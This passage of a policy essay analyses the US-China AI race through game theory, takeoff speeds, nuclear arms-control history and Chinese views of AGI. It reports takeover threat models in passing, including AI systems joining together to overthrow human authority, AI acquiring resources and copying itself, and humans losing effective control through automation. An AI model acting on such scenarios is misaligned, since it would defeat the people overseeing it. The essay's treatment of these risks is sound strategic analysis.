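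A country whose rival holds back should build superintelligence only if the expected result is better than 0:

(1 − *q*)*W* + *qD* > 0

This is true if *q* is below *W*/(*W* + |*D*|), where |*D*| is the size of the loss. The race is a prisoner's dilemma below this threshold and a stag hunt (a coordination game) above it. If doom is as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 50%, as Ash supposed. It falls to 10% if doom is nine times as bad, and to 1% if doom is 99 times as bad.

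The formula doesn't include how much a country would lose if its rival won, so Ash's fear of finishing second cannot turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. But the size of that loss does affect how much the countries need to trust each other. If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good and the chance of losing control is 20%, a country should hold back when it is more than 44% sure that its rival will. If finishing second were also twice as bad as winning is good, it would have to be more than 55% sure.

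The required trust is also much higher close to the threshold. At a 12% chance of losing control, just above the 10% threshold, a country would have to be 81% sure that its rival would hold back. So even if the post is right that the race is a stag hunt, racing could be rational for a country with ordinary doubts about its rival. The same applies to the trust dilemma that Katzke and Futerman describe.

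How much worse doom is than winning is also open to question. One commenter on *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* argued that someone who wanted to fill the universe with their own values might consider winning at least as important as avoiding extinction, and that an individual leader might see superintelligence as a way to escape ageing and death. The author replied that most government decision-makers are not thinking about life extension, although heads of AI companies might be. Two leaders with the same estimate of the danger could therefore be playing different games because they value the outcomes differently.

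Timelines would matter here mainly by changing *q*, the chance of losing control. If a short timeline left less time for safety research and raised *q* from 5% to 15%, it could turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt.

### Sabotage as a third choice

A country that doesn't trust its rival to hold back could try to stop that rival, as Hendrycks and colleagues propose in their deterrence plan. Root's model begins with a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation would produce the most economic growth, but the model's dominant outcome is mutual sabotage.

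Besides pre-emptive strikes, Root adds repeated play and "wonder weapons" from an AGI breakthrough, and both also make the rivalry less stable. The result for repeated play differs from that of Abraham and colleagues, in whose model countries can use later rounds to punish cheating. Whether repetition produces cooperation depends on what the countries can do to each other between rounds and whether they can go back to cooperating.

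The prospects for cooperation improve when Root adds dangers that accumulate over time, such as misuse, the spread of dangerous technology and AI that does not do what its developers intended. These dangers could give both countries a reason to work together to limit the spread of AGI. As in the other models, a shared danger favors restraint more than a winner-take-all prize does.

### When can a leader buy off a laggard?

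A leader could also persuade its rival to stay out of the race by sharing technology. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a deal in which the laggard stops its research. For each new discovery the leader makes, it gives the laggard an older one that it has already tested, so the gap between them stays the same. The laggard gets useful technology without paying for research, and both countries suffer fewer accidents because only one of them is experimenting. The race resumes if either country cheats.

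Under this deal, the laggard accepts that the leader will reach transformative AI first. If ordinary AI advances are worth little, a laggard that is far enough behind will drop out even without a deal. But if those advances are valuable and the stakes of the final race are high, a deal may work only when the gap is neither too small nor too large.

In one of the paper's examples, the deal works when the laggard is two discoveries behind. A laggard only one behind would rather try to overtake the leader. If it is three or more behind, the leader is too confident of winning to share anything.

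Higher stakes can make a deal easier to reach. In the example, a country that loses the race loses 4 units of payoff in every later round. If that loss were only 1, no deal would be possible, whatever the gap between the countries. The laggard would accept a deal even when close behind, but the leader would have less to fear from a race and would rather keep its discoveries to itself.

Sharing technology can also sustain a deal that cash payments cannot. If the leader paid the laggard in cash, the gap would keep growing until the laggard could no longer threaten to rejoin the race. The leader could then stop paying, so a laggard that foresaw this would reject the deal at the start. Shared technology keeps the laggard close enough for its threat to remain credible. For some parameter values, the deal holds even if the leader cannot tell whether the laggard is doing secret research.

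The deal needs a fairly long timeline. In the example, the leader has a 40% chance of making a discovery in each round, and each discovery has a 10% chance of leading to transformative AI. If the leader works alone, reaching transformative AI takes 25 rounds on average, so the laggard receives benefits for a long time in return for coming second. If the next discovery were likely to end the race, the laggard would get very little before it lost.

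The pace of discovery is constant in this model, but a fast takeoff could quickly widen the gap between the countries beyond the range in which a deal works. A country that is six months behind is one discovery behind if each discovery takes six months, but six behind if each takes one month. With a gap that large, the leader may no longer see any reason to share.

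## Would slow, continuous progress bring a manageable balance or a permanent arms race?

A slow takeoff gives rivals time to copy each other's advances, learn from accidents and negotiate, but it also gives them time to arm. Slow progress makes a stable balance easier to reach, but it is not enough on its own. The United States and the Soviet Union took 23 years to agree on limits for their nuclear forces. By then they could count each other's missiles, and neither could disarm the other in a surprise attack. AI makes counting harder and might one day make a disarming attack possible.

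### Why slow progress might be manageable

If progress is slow, being a few months behind is only a small disadvantage. When capability doubles every two years, a country six months behind the leader is still 84% as capable. As Astral Codex Ten argues, electricity, cars and computers gave nobody lasting dominance. Benz and Ford got rich, but Toyota and Tesla came to matter just as much, and the centre of chip manufacturing is now in Taiwan, far from where the computer's pioneers worked.

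A follower can also copy instead of inventing. According to Astral Codex Ten, this is China's strategy, which some observers call "fast follow". China accepts models one or two years behind America's while it builds up its own chip industry, and tries to put AI into factories, robots and drones sooner than America does. This is sensible if AI progresses only modestly in a year, but it would be reckless if American AI might reach superintelligence in that time.

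Slow progress also leaves time to find the faults in one system before building the next. Rivals that expect to deal with each other for years can punish cheating, and in some of the game-theoretic models this is enough to sustain restraint.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, give the fullest version of this case in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They accept that AI may keep getting more capable indefinitely, but they expect organisations to give it power slowly, because a system has to prove itself on minor tasks before anyone trusts it with important decisions. They also expect AI to take over AI research gradually, with no single moment at which self-improvement begins.

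In their view, racing is an old problem with known remedies. Steamboat operators, mine owners and meatpackers all neglected safety to compete until regulation made them pay for the harm. Among self-driving car companies, Waymo was cautious and now leads. Cruise was more aggressive, lost its licence and fell behind, and Uber, whose safety culture was notoriously lax, had to sell its self-driving unit.

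Narayanan and Kapoor apply similar reasoning to countries. They argue that a country that lets companies deploy unsafe AI will suffer most of the accidents itself, so it gains little by neglecting safety. They compare AI to nuclear power. Countries raced to build nuclear weapons but not reactors, and fear of accidents at home held the reactor industry back.

This argument covers only part of the rivalry. Narayanan and Kapoor leave out military AI, and they set aside cyberattacks on other countries when they discuss races. In both uses, a government can gain by getting ahead while somebody else suffers the harm. They also concede that social media went differently from self-driving cars. TikTok pushed its competitors to rely more on recommendation algorithms, and regulators were slow to respond. Accidents are a useful warning only if people can tell what caused them, and the slow response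 was partly because social harms were hard to trace to a particular product.

The two returned to the subject in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), Thompson had asked whether AI is a normal technology. He thought its risks were abnormal because dangerous abilities can emerge without developers expecting them.

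Narayanan and Kapoor reply that restricting access to AI gains a few months at most, because states can match the best models within months and AI has no physical bottleneck like enriched uranium. They would rather invest in resilience, such as helping hospitals and power grid operators find their own security holes. They cite the early internet as a precedent, when 15-year-olds could bring down major shopping sites and search engines until software improved and repairs became faster.

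But Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect a smooth transition by default, and they think the US government is bad at the ordinary policymaking that resilience requires. Institutions can also waste the time that slow progress gives them, as they did in the early decades of the automobile, when carmakers were not held responsible for safety.

### Could one side still pull away?

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the AI 2027 project, argued in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019) that a slow takeoff could still end with one side dominant. He imagined AI progress as an Industrial Revolution running 10 to 100 times as fast as the original. He gave at least a 30% chance that a single AI project would gain the ability to take over the world.

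His argument starts with warships, the best of which in 1850 were obsolete by 1860, when a single iron-hulled steamship could have beaten a whole fleet of older ships. From cases like this he concluded that, at several points since industrialisation, a great power 30 years ahead of everyone else could have conquered the world. If progress is 10 times as fast, the necessary lead shrinks to three years, and at 100 times it is about four months. Leads of these lengths are fairly common in technology.

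The leader would also have to keep its discoveries secret. Kokotajlo thought it could, because leaks and spying depend on people and would not speed up as much as research. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still took four years longer than the United States to build a bomb.

He later found a serious mistake, which he explains in his *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (DSA stands for decisive strategic advantage). When every project speeds up, the same lead in ideas amounts to fewer months. Suppose each project finds ten ideas a year and the leader has 30 that nobody else has, which puts it three years ahead. If every project starts finding 100 ideas a year, those 30 ideas are a lead of less than four months. The lead needed for dominance also shrinks, from 30 years to three, but three years of progress is now 300 ideas, and the leader's advantage is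 still only 30.

The outcome depends on how much of the leader's progress comes from its own secret work. Kokotajlo compares two projects to identical cars that join a motorway three seconds apart. As they accelerate, the distance between them grows, but they stay three seconds apart. If every project kept all its ideas to itself, the leader would likewise stay three years ahead, and at the faster pace that lead would amount to 300 ideas. But if 90% of the cars' acceleration comes from a wind that pushes them both, as published discoveries do for the projects, the gap in seconds shrinks dramatically.

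Kokotajlo withdrew the argument but still believed its conclusion that dominance is possible. He guessed that in a takeoff lasting several years, a company that did 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start would probably be able to dominate. Paul Christiano, whose forecast he had been answering, agreed that a major power might pull far enough ahead to win a war easily, but doubted that a company could. Kokotajlo replied that a company would not have to fight a government if it could take one over through lobbying and subterfuge.

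Narayanan and Kapoor write that AI companies are sharing less of their research, which should help a leader stay ahead. But they also believe states can match the best models within months, and if so, secrecy is not yet working very well.

A country might also gain dominance without attacking anyone, by outgrowing the rest of the world. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* considers the possibility that growth after AGI is superexponential, meaning that the growth rate keeps rising. Suppose two countries follow the same accelerating path and one is a year ahead. The leader always has the higher growth rate, so its economy keeps getting larger relative to the other's. A commenter on the LessWrong version adds that if one country's technology advances at 100 times the normal speed, its ideas will not leak to others 100 times as fast.

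Even a constant difference in growth rates adds up quickly. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), an Astral Codex Ten post about the AI Futures Project's proposal for a joint US-Chinese slowdown, gives an example in which the American economy grows by 150% a year and China's by 100%. Such growth may be continuous, though few people would call it slow. If the two economies start out equal, the American one is about nine times as large after ten years.

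### Sudden effects of continuous progress

Continuous progress can still be fast. Astral Codex Ten compares it to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but steep. Tom Davidson's model has no sudden jump, yet it predicts that AI will go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years, and become significantly superhuman within another year.

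Steady progress can also have a sudden effect when the work left to people limits the pace of research. If AI does 90% of AI research instantly and people do the rest at their old pace, research can go at most ten times as fast. At 99%, the limit is 100 times as fast, and at 100%, people no longer limit the pace. So even if the share of research that AI can do rises steadily, most of the acceleration may come at the end.

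Nuclear deterrence has a similar threshold. Suppose a country has ten missile submarines at sea, and any one of them could do enough damage to deter an attack. A rival that wants to strike first has to find all ten. If finding one does not help it find the others, its chances are:

| Chance of finding each submarine | Chance of finding all ten |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 99% | 90% |

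Going from 50% to 90% would be a great technical achievement but would still leave a two-in-three chance that at least one submarine survived. A further rise to 99% would remove most of that protection. The defender could respond with decoys or quieter submarines, but only if it noticed the danger in time.

Individual abilities may also improve in bursts. A commenter on Kokotajlo's review suggested that researchers make rapid progress when they first succeed in a new area, because the easy problems are still unsolved, then slow down. Overall progress could therefore look smooth while one military ability jumped ahead. Strategic stability depends less on whether AI progress as a whole is continuous than on whether it is about to cross a threshold like the one for submarines, and whether both sides would know.

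### A race with no finish line

If nobody can gain a decisive advantage, the race may have no obvious stopping point. Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, describes a scenario in which the United States and China advance more or less in step and neither dares to attack. The result could be a Cold War-style standoff, including proxy wars that might escalate. Even a large lead might not be decisive. The United States was far more powerful than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, but still failed to achieve its political goals.

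The longer a standoff lasts, the greater the total risk of war. With a 1% chance of a major war each year, the risk is about 10% over ten years but 39% over fifty. Advocates of racing could reasonably say that a quick victory would avoid this buildup of risk, if one were possible and safe.

The rivalry could also fade. In the "Plateau" scenario from the Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI*, AI progress stalls in late 2026 and talk of an arms race dies down because officials no longer expect AI to give anyone a decisive military edge. But in one of its two endings, a last enormous training run succeeds. A competitor matches it within four months with a freely available model, whose stripped-down safeguards lead to a wave of cyberattacks. The stall has not happened, but the scenario shows how a quiet period could leave governments unprepared for another advance.

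A longer contest gives more countries time to join, and the number of relationships to manage rises from one between two rivals to ten among five. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* considers what would happen if Europe caught up under an agreement in which countries put their data centres where rivals could destroy them. If some of Europe's data centres were within reach of the United States and the rest within reach of China, the United States would need China's help to stop Europe from cheating. China and Europe could also cheat together.

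Cheaper technology would eventually make the problem much worse. *Introducing Plan A* warns that once a university-sized computer can train dangerous AI, no agreement could rule out a few hidden machines. The RAND collection edited by Kreps and colleagues considers whether AGI would mainly give more actors access to destructive power, rather than change the balance between the nuclear powers.

Competition also creates constant pressure to hand decisions to AI. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that requiring a person to approve everything an AI system does removes much of the benefit of automation. The person then starts approving decisions without checking, or the system loses out to a less safe one. They think monitoring, audits and automatic cut-offs can preserve control without slowing everything down. That may work in a business, but an army whose officers stop to check the AI's decisions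 could lose to a faster one.

Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy* that people who formally control AI but cannot exercise that control have already lost it. Governments could reach this point through many small decisions that each looked sensible at the time. After withdrawing his 2019 argument, Kokotajlo came to think the most plausible disaster involved many AI systems joining together to overthrow human authority. A slow takeoff leaves more time to prevent this, but also more time to give AI responsibilities that would be hard to take back.

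Slowing down can even increase fear of a breakout. Plan A would pause AI software improvements around 2030 while the number of chips kept growing. The AI Futures Project estimates that every tenfold increase in computing power would make an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. Forethought calculates that with 100 times as much computing power by 2033, an explosion that would once have taken a year could take two weeks. After another 100-fold increase by 2040, it could take less than a day.

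Companies would also have published algorithms that the agreement banned them from using, so anyone who cheated could switch to better software almost immediately. Each country might then break the agreement for fear that another was about to. Forethought leans towards restricting chips first and letting software improve slowly, although it accepts that AI made more capable through extra computing power may be easier to check.

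### How the nuclear balance became more stable

The US-Soviet nuclear rivalry is the closest precedent, and it became more dangerous before it became safer. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, three years after the United States proposed international control of atomic energy in the Baruch Plan. Both countries had hydrogen bombs by the mid-1950s. For much of that decade they relied on bombers at a limited number of airfields, where a surprise attack might destroy them, so each side had a reason to strike first in a crisis.

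Fear of a breakthrough added to the build-up. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, many Americans believed it was far ahead in long-range missiles. By late 1961, American satellite photographs had helped show that the Soviets had only a handful. The United States still went on to deploy more than a thousand of its own. Its total stockpile of nuclear warheads grew from fewer than 200 in 1949 to more than 31,000 in 1967.

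The most important change was that both sides became able to retaliate after a surprise attack. The United States sent its first submarine armed with Polaris missiles on patrol in 1960. By the late 1960s, the Soviet Union also had missile submarines and large numbers of missiles in hardened silos. Neither country could expect to destroy enough of the other's weapons to save itself.

Satellites made it possible to verify limits on those weapons without inspections on Soviet territory, which Soviet leaders had long resisted. Missile silos and submarine yards are large and hard to hide, so each country could count the other's launchers from space.

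Even so, the Cuban missile crisis brought the two countries close to nuclear war in 1962, 13 years after the first Soviet test. They set up a hotline and agreed to a partial test ban the following year. In May 1972 they signed the first agreements limiting their strategic forces. One froze the number of missile launchers for five years. The other, the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, restricted missile defences, so that neither side could hope to strike first and then shelter from retaliation.

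The arms race continued in a different form. The 1972 limits applied to launchers but not to warheads, so both countries put several warheads on each missile. The agreements did make the competition more predictable.

By this standard, even a slow AI takeoff might be too fast. A ten-year takeoff would give governments less than half the 23 years between the first Soviet bomb and the 1972 agreements, and Davidson's four years would give them about a sixth. AI rivals might need less time because they would start with satellites, hotlines and decades of experience in arms control. But the nuclear powers also needed luck to avoid war during those 23 years, and one case of rivals avoiding war is not much evidence that the next rivals will.

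### What would an AI balance need besides time?

Each side would need a way to retaliate even after falling behind. Nuclear weapons provide this for now. The political scientist James Fearon doubts that AGI will make a disarming strike possible, and he expects nuclear weapons to keep serving this purpose. Rivals could help protect their ability to retaliate by limiting AI-guided submarine hunting and missile defence, much as the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited interceptors. Without such limits, a country might see its rival's AI progress as a threat to its only means of deterrence.

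Threatening data centres would be a poor substitute. Under nuclear deterrence, fear of retaliation discourages an attack. Under Plan A, China is supposed to destroy America's data centres if the United States cheats, but it would expect to lose its own in return. As Forethought points out, this would discourage China from enforcing the agreement. The United States might also have copied its best models elsewhere before the attack, which would leave it ahead.

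AI rivals would also need something they could count. A trained model is a file that people can copy, but advanced chips come from a few factories and most are in enormous data centres. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* (2026) argues that if both countries know where all the chips are, they can make an agreement that does not depend on trust. The AI Futures Project estimates that investigators could find 98.5% of existing chips, and that a country would need more than a decade to start an intelligence explosion with the rest.

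Those estimates come from people who want the plan to succeed. Counting chips also has the same weakness as counting launchers, because better algorithms get more capability out of each chip, just as multiple warheads made each missile more destructive. An agreement would therefore have to restrict software too, or lower its chip limits as algorithms improved.

Inspectors and their governments also have to act faster than a cheater, which may be impossible if a breakout takes only two weeks. This is a strong reason not to let unused chips and banned algorithms pile up during a slowdown, even if AI is improving slowly. Military commanders would need enough control over their own AI systems to halt those systems while the two governments worked out what had happened.

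Finally, an agreement has to last. *Introducing Plan A* notes that the START treaties limited American and Russian nuclear weapons for decades, but the last of them was suspended in 2023 and expired in 2026. The nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years. In June 2026 the historian Niall Ferguson, writing for the Hoover Institution, saw little sign of any AI arms control agreement between the United States and China, and thought that only money and physics were holding back the race.

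Plan A is meant to avoid an endless standoff by giving the slowdown a purpose and a rough end date. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the plan would spread the development of superintelligence over "maybe a decade or so" instead of a single year. Meanwhile, researchers would use AI about as capable as the best human experts to work out how to make more powerful systems safe. If they had not succeeded by about 2040, governments would have to extend the agreement just when a breakout could be fastest.

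## Do the United States and China expect AGI at the same time, and does it matter?

Under an agreement like Plan A, the United States and China would limit the development of AGI, which they may expect at different times. The widest gap in expectations is between the leading American AI companies, which expect AGI within a few years, and the Chinese government, whose plans to 2030 are mostly about putting AI to use. The two governments are closer, because the US government has not consistently acted as if AGI were imminent either.

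This difference in expectations could make an agreement easier to accept, since a government that doubts AGI is coming gives up little by promising not to build it. But that government also has little reason to want an agreement, and some reason to suspect that the offer is a trick.

### What do Chinese officials expect?

China's main AI policy, AI Plus, aims to spread AI through 90% of the economy by 2030, according to The Star's *China’s five-year plan emphasises ‘orderly’ AI development amid global tech volatility* (2026). The five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 makes AI Plus a top national priority. AI Safety in China's *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026) reports that the previous plan treated AI mainly as frontier research. VandeHei's *Inside China's mind on AI* (2026) describes Beijing as focused on domestic AI use that it can monitor and steer.

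The new plan also mentions AGI. Xinhua's *China to advance smart economy, promote digital, intelligent development* (2026) translates the draft as a call to "explore development paths of artificial general intelligence". Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) describes the plan as the first consequential national policy document to include the term. But the forum post *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan* points out that the reference takes up less than half a sentence in about 140 pages. According to AI Safety in China, the word "explore" implies neither a short timeline nor confidence in any one approach.

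The Chinese term for AGI, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, can also mean "general-purpose AI". China's Politburo used it in 2023, a few months after ChatGPT came out. ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question* notes that the Party newspaper soon explained it as AI that can do several kinds of task. The industry ministry then offered funding for "AGI" data centres with 1,024 chips each, while American companies were building clusters of 100,000.

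ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* argues that the modest reading no longer holds, because the 2026 plan lists AGI separately from general-purpose large models. That is a good argument about what the term means, but it doesn't show when Beijing expects AGI. Not all Chinese specialists accept it. In June 2026 Lu Chuanying, a professor at Tongji University, wrote that China's strategic documents do not explicitly use the concept of AGI (in Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026, *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*). He contrasts an American strategy of concentrating resources on the most capable models with a Chinese strategy of building AI into the whole economy.

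China's leader, Xi Jinping, called AI an "epoch-making technological transformation" in January 2026 and wanted a "whole-of-nation" effort to develop Chinese technology. According to TechRadar's *Xi Jinping pushes China's AI ambition but warns against idle capacity* (2026), he also warned provincial governments against reckless spending, after an earlier building boom left data centres idle. His statements look more like industrial policy than preparation for superintelligence within a few years.

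Chinese officials take loss of control seriously. A 2024 safety framework issued under China's internet regulator said that future AI might acquire resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control. NDTV's *Explained* reports that the 2025 version added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence. In July 2026 Xi said that AI should "always remain under human control".

But a government can prepare for a danger without thinking it is close, and the framework places the danger "in the future" without giving a date. In September 2026 the state security minister, Chen Yixin, published an essay on AI risks that put social stability first and did not mention human extinction, according to Thorbecke's *AI Armageddon looks different from China*. Officials may also be confident that they could regain control. The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety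 calls* (2026) suggests that Beijing could respond to a rogue AI by unplugging it, blacking out the internet and arresting those responsible.

### Are Chinese companies and researchers different?

Several Chinese companies are openly trying to build AGI. DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, has said, "Our destination is AGI." Yang Zhilin of Moonshot AI called building AGI the only meaningful thing to do in the next ten years. Baidu's Robin Li, by contrast, said that today's best systems are far from AGI and that nobody knows how to get there.

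Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, went furthest, saying at the company's annual conference in September 2025 that AGI "now appears to be a certainty" and laying out a path from there to superintelligence that improves itself. ChinaTalk (2025) described this as the first time a major Chinese technology company had seriously promoted superintelligence. Alibaba sells cloud computing, so Wu also had a commercial interest in making the forecast. The company had promised about $52 billion over three years for cloud and AI infrastructure, or $17.5 billion a year, compared with Amazon's capital spending of $78 billion in 2024.

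Chinese companies often mean something less dramatic by AGI. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) found that they define it as AI "smart enough to do human work" and treat it as one long-term goal among several. *AI Prophecy from Hangzhou* describes a "faith gap", in which Chinese technologists constantly talk about AGI without believing in it. Qian argues in *Inside China's Giant AGI Wiki* that anyone asking whether China believes in AGI should first decide what they mean by "AGI" and who they mean by "China".

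In 2026 some of these companies turned to AI systems that can improve themselves. Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.AI, told employees in July that the company would spend the next two years on such systems. According to Mint's *China also thinks AI could kill us* (2026), he also promised billions of dollars for safety work, including research into how AI makes decisions. Tencent's chief AI scientist has called self-improvement "a very plain idea".

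But these companies don't seem to expect it to lead to an explosion soon. Chan reports in *China is scared of AI* that they think takeoff is still far away, because they have less computing power and have seen slower progress. In *Trump on superintelligence*, jacquesthibs (2026) has the impression that they are becoming "AGI-pilled but not ASI-pilled", meaning they believe in AGI but not superintelligence. If so, they disagree with Silicon Valley as much about takeoff speed as about timelines. A company that expects AGI soon but a slow takeoff has little reason to fear reaching AGI a year after a competitor.

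There is much less evidence about Chinese researchers. In 2016, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, asking when AI would do every task better and more cheaply than people. The median answer was 30 years among respondents from Asia and 74 among those from North America. The survey is far too old to describe current opinion, but it gives reason not to assume that Chinese researchers have always been the sceptics. More recently, a participant in unofficial AI dialogues commented on ChinaTalk's article that they had met more sceptics than believers.

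### The debate among China analysts

ChinaTalk presented the evidence as a debate between a believer and a sceptic, and judged that the sceptic had the stronger case, especially about the government. In January 2025 the Bank of China announced a trillion yuan of AI support over five years, or about $28 billion a year, while the American data-centre venture Stargate was planning to spend $100 billion a year. The Chinese money was meant for robots, new materials and biomanufacturing as well as chips and models.

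The article dates from early 2025. CSET's *Chinese artificial general intelligence myths and misinformation*, by William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang, takes the other side and describes China as on a quest for AGI. The question was still open in September 2026, when Thompson (2026) interviewed a dozen specialists for *How China Thinks About AI*.

Public statements cannot settle the question, because people can easily make them without believing them. Founders who need money have a reason to promise AGI, and Chinese officials have a reason to repeat the Party's wording. Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang said that China would not engage in "unrestrained international competition". ChinaTalk's believer dismisses this as diplomacy, since a country that was racing would also want to keep its rival calm.

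China's actions are better evidence of when it expects AGI than its statements are. Baidu demonstrated its chatbot in March 2023 but had to wait months for a licence to release it to the public, which suggests that the government was not in a hurry. China also added more than a million AI chips in 2024 but scattered them among small, underused clusters. People who doubt that China expects AGI soon argue that anyone convinced it was near would have brought the chips together. Those who think China does expect it soon blame American export controls for keeping the best chips out of the country.

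China's fast-following strategy is also ambiguous evidence of what its leaders believe about superintelligence. Astral Codex Ten argues that they accept weaker models because they don't really believe in it. But those leaders expect to need about ten years to catch up in chips, and a government that believed in superintelligence but couldn't get enough chips might follow much the same strategy for lack of a better one.

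China's leaders probably do not expect AGI, as American companies use the term, before 2030. The clearest sign that they had changed their minds would be a decision to pool the country's chips, money and researchers in one project.

### Does Washington believe the American companies?

Anthropic expects transformative AI by 2028, and other American AI companies also say it is only years away. These forecasts help sell shares and products, but the companies have also acted on them, spending far more on AI than Chinese companies have.

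The US government talks more about winning than about dates. President Trump wrote in September 2026 that America was "leading China, and all others". He also began calling AI "super intelligence", and CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026) reports that China's foreign ministry said it "attaches importance" to the change. *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026) recounts that Trump wrote before meeting Xi that month that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", and said afterwards that he still meant to outpace China. By November he was talking about "joint guardrails". None of this shows when he expects AGI. His former AI czar wanted to let Chinese AI run on American chips, which would have been reckless if superintelligence had been two years away.

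American policy can look much more deliberate from Beijing than it is. Lu writes that the United States has been systematically laying the groundwork for AGI since 2016, starting with an Obama administration report. But that report endorsed the view that general AI was at least decades away. American analysts may be making the same mistake when they read China's 2017 plan as an AGI programme.

### Did Chinese views change in 2026?

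Concern about dangerous AI grew in China during 2026. In April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, whose ability to find security flaws alarmed the Chinese government. The government pushed Chinese companies to match the model, and in August Z.AI claimed to have done so.

In November *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that an "intelligence explosion" could produce AI whose goals conflict with human expectations and threaten human survival. jacquesthibs quotes the China analyst Matt Sheehan, who called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. Some readers thought the warning reflected only the journal's own view, and some took the Chinese phrase for "intelligence explosion" more loosely, to mean a "burst" of intelligence. The article did not call for slowing down.

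The response to Mythos suggests that demonstrations affect Beijing more than forecasts do. It also shows that alarm can make a government speed up AI development. Chinese officials and companies are taking AI's dangers and AI self-improvement more seriously than they did in 2025, but there is still little sign that the leadership has adopted a short timeline.

### Racing against a country that isn't racing

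If China is mainly trying to spread AI through its economy, that weakens an argument Thompson often hears, that America must slow down but can't because China won't. If the race is a coordination game, China's lack of an all-out AGI programme gives America some of the reassurance it needs to hold back.

China's position as a fast follower is only partly reassuring, because it stays close behind. Chinese engineers told Mint's reporters that they trail American companies by months or more. If the United States stopped, China could copy what American companies had already done and catch up. To go further, it would have to do the hardest research itself, with fewer chips. A pause would therefore use up the American lead but not immediately put China far ahead.

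Racing by the leader could also push the follower to race. Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher, wrote in September 2026 that he expected AI to match his own specialist work within six months to a year. He carried on because he thought other companies would build the same systems anyway, and said he had "no choice but to join the cruel arms race". He particularly did not want Anthropic to control AGI, an outcome he compared to Hitler getting the atomic bomb first. ChinaTalk's *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* finds overwhelming support for him online, and concludes that the Chinese developers closest to the American AI community are starting to see that community as motivated by anti-Chinese ideology.

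The same hostility makes offers of restraint hard to believe. Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for slower AI development in September 2026, but also said a Chinese lead would "pose grave danger" and wanted to keep the controls on chips. China's foreign ministry dismissed American calls for a slowdown as "fearmongering" and part of a Cold War playbook. Someone who thinks superintelligence is near can reasonably want both a slowdown and chip controls, but to someone who doesn't, warnings of danger look like an excuse for the controls. Chan asks why China would agree to slow down if it doesn't think a crisis is imminent.

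### A bargain between a believer and a sceptic

One country could pay the other to join an agreement not to build AGI. Suppose the agreement would last five years and include inspections. One country thinks there is a 60% chance of AGI in that time without an agreement, and the other thinks there is a 10% chance.

The numbers in this example are invented. The believer fears loss of control more than it wants the prize, so it expects AGI to leave it 50 points worse off. The sceptic sees mainly the prize and would expect AGI to leave it 40 points better off. Inspections leave the believer 5 points worse off and the sceptic 10 points worse off, because the sceptic dislikes foreign inspectors more.

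The agreement is worth 25 points to the believer (60% of 50, minus 5). It costs the sceptic 14 points (10% of 40, plus 10). Any payment between 14 and 25 points therefore leaves both better off by their own estimates. In general:

room for a deal = (believer's probability × harm avoided − its inspection cost) − (sceptic's probability × prize given up + its inspection cost)

| | Believer would pay up to | Sceptic needs at least | Room for a deal |
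|---|---|---|---|
| Believer at 60%, sceptic at 10% | 25 | 14 | 11 |
| Sceptic moves to 30% | 25 | 22 | 3 |
| Sceptic moves to 60% | 25 | 34 | None (−9) |
| Believer moves to 10% instead | 0 | 14 | None (−14) |
| 60% and 10%, prize 20 points larger for both | 13 | 16 | None (−3) |
| Both at 60%, prize 20 points larger for both | 13 | 46 | None (−33) |
| Both at 60%, and both expect 50 points of harm | 25 | Nothing (it gains 20) | 45 |

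No deal is possible once the sceptic's estimate passes 37.5%. A larger prize lowers that threshold, because the sceptic wants more for giving up AGI and the believer will offer less to prevent it. If both countries believe in short timelines and a large prize, one will offer far less than the other wants.

The last row shows that short timelines alone are not the problem. If the sceptic comes to believe that AGI is dangerous as well as close, it benefits from the agreement without being paid. The worst case for a deal is a sceptic that comes to believe AGI is close and valuable but doubts that it could get out of control, which is roughly what "AGI-pilled but not ASI-pilled" describes.

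In the first row, inspections account for 10 of the 14 points the sceptic needs, so less intrusive inspections would do more to win it over than promises about AGI. If it suspected that the inspectors were spies, and put the harm of their presence at 25 points instead of 10, it would need 29 points and there would be no deal.

A country that is sceptical about AGI would put little value on a share of AGI's future benefits in return for joining an agreement, because it doubts there will be any. It would rather have lower tariffs or access to markets now. It would probably like advanced chips even more, but those would help it race if the agreement collapsed.

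Making an offer can also remove the disagreement that made a deal possible. If one country offers a lot to stop AGI, the other may wonder what the first country knows. An offer that raised the sceptic's estimate from 10% to 40% would raise the minimum it would accept from 14 points to 26, more than the believer would give.

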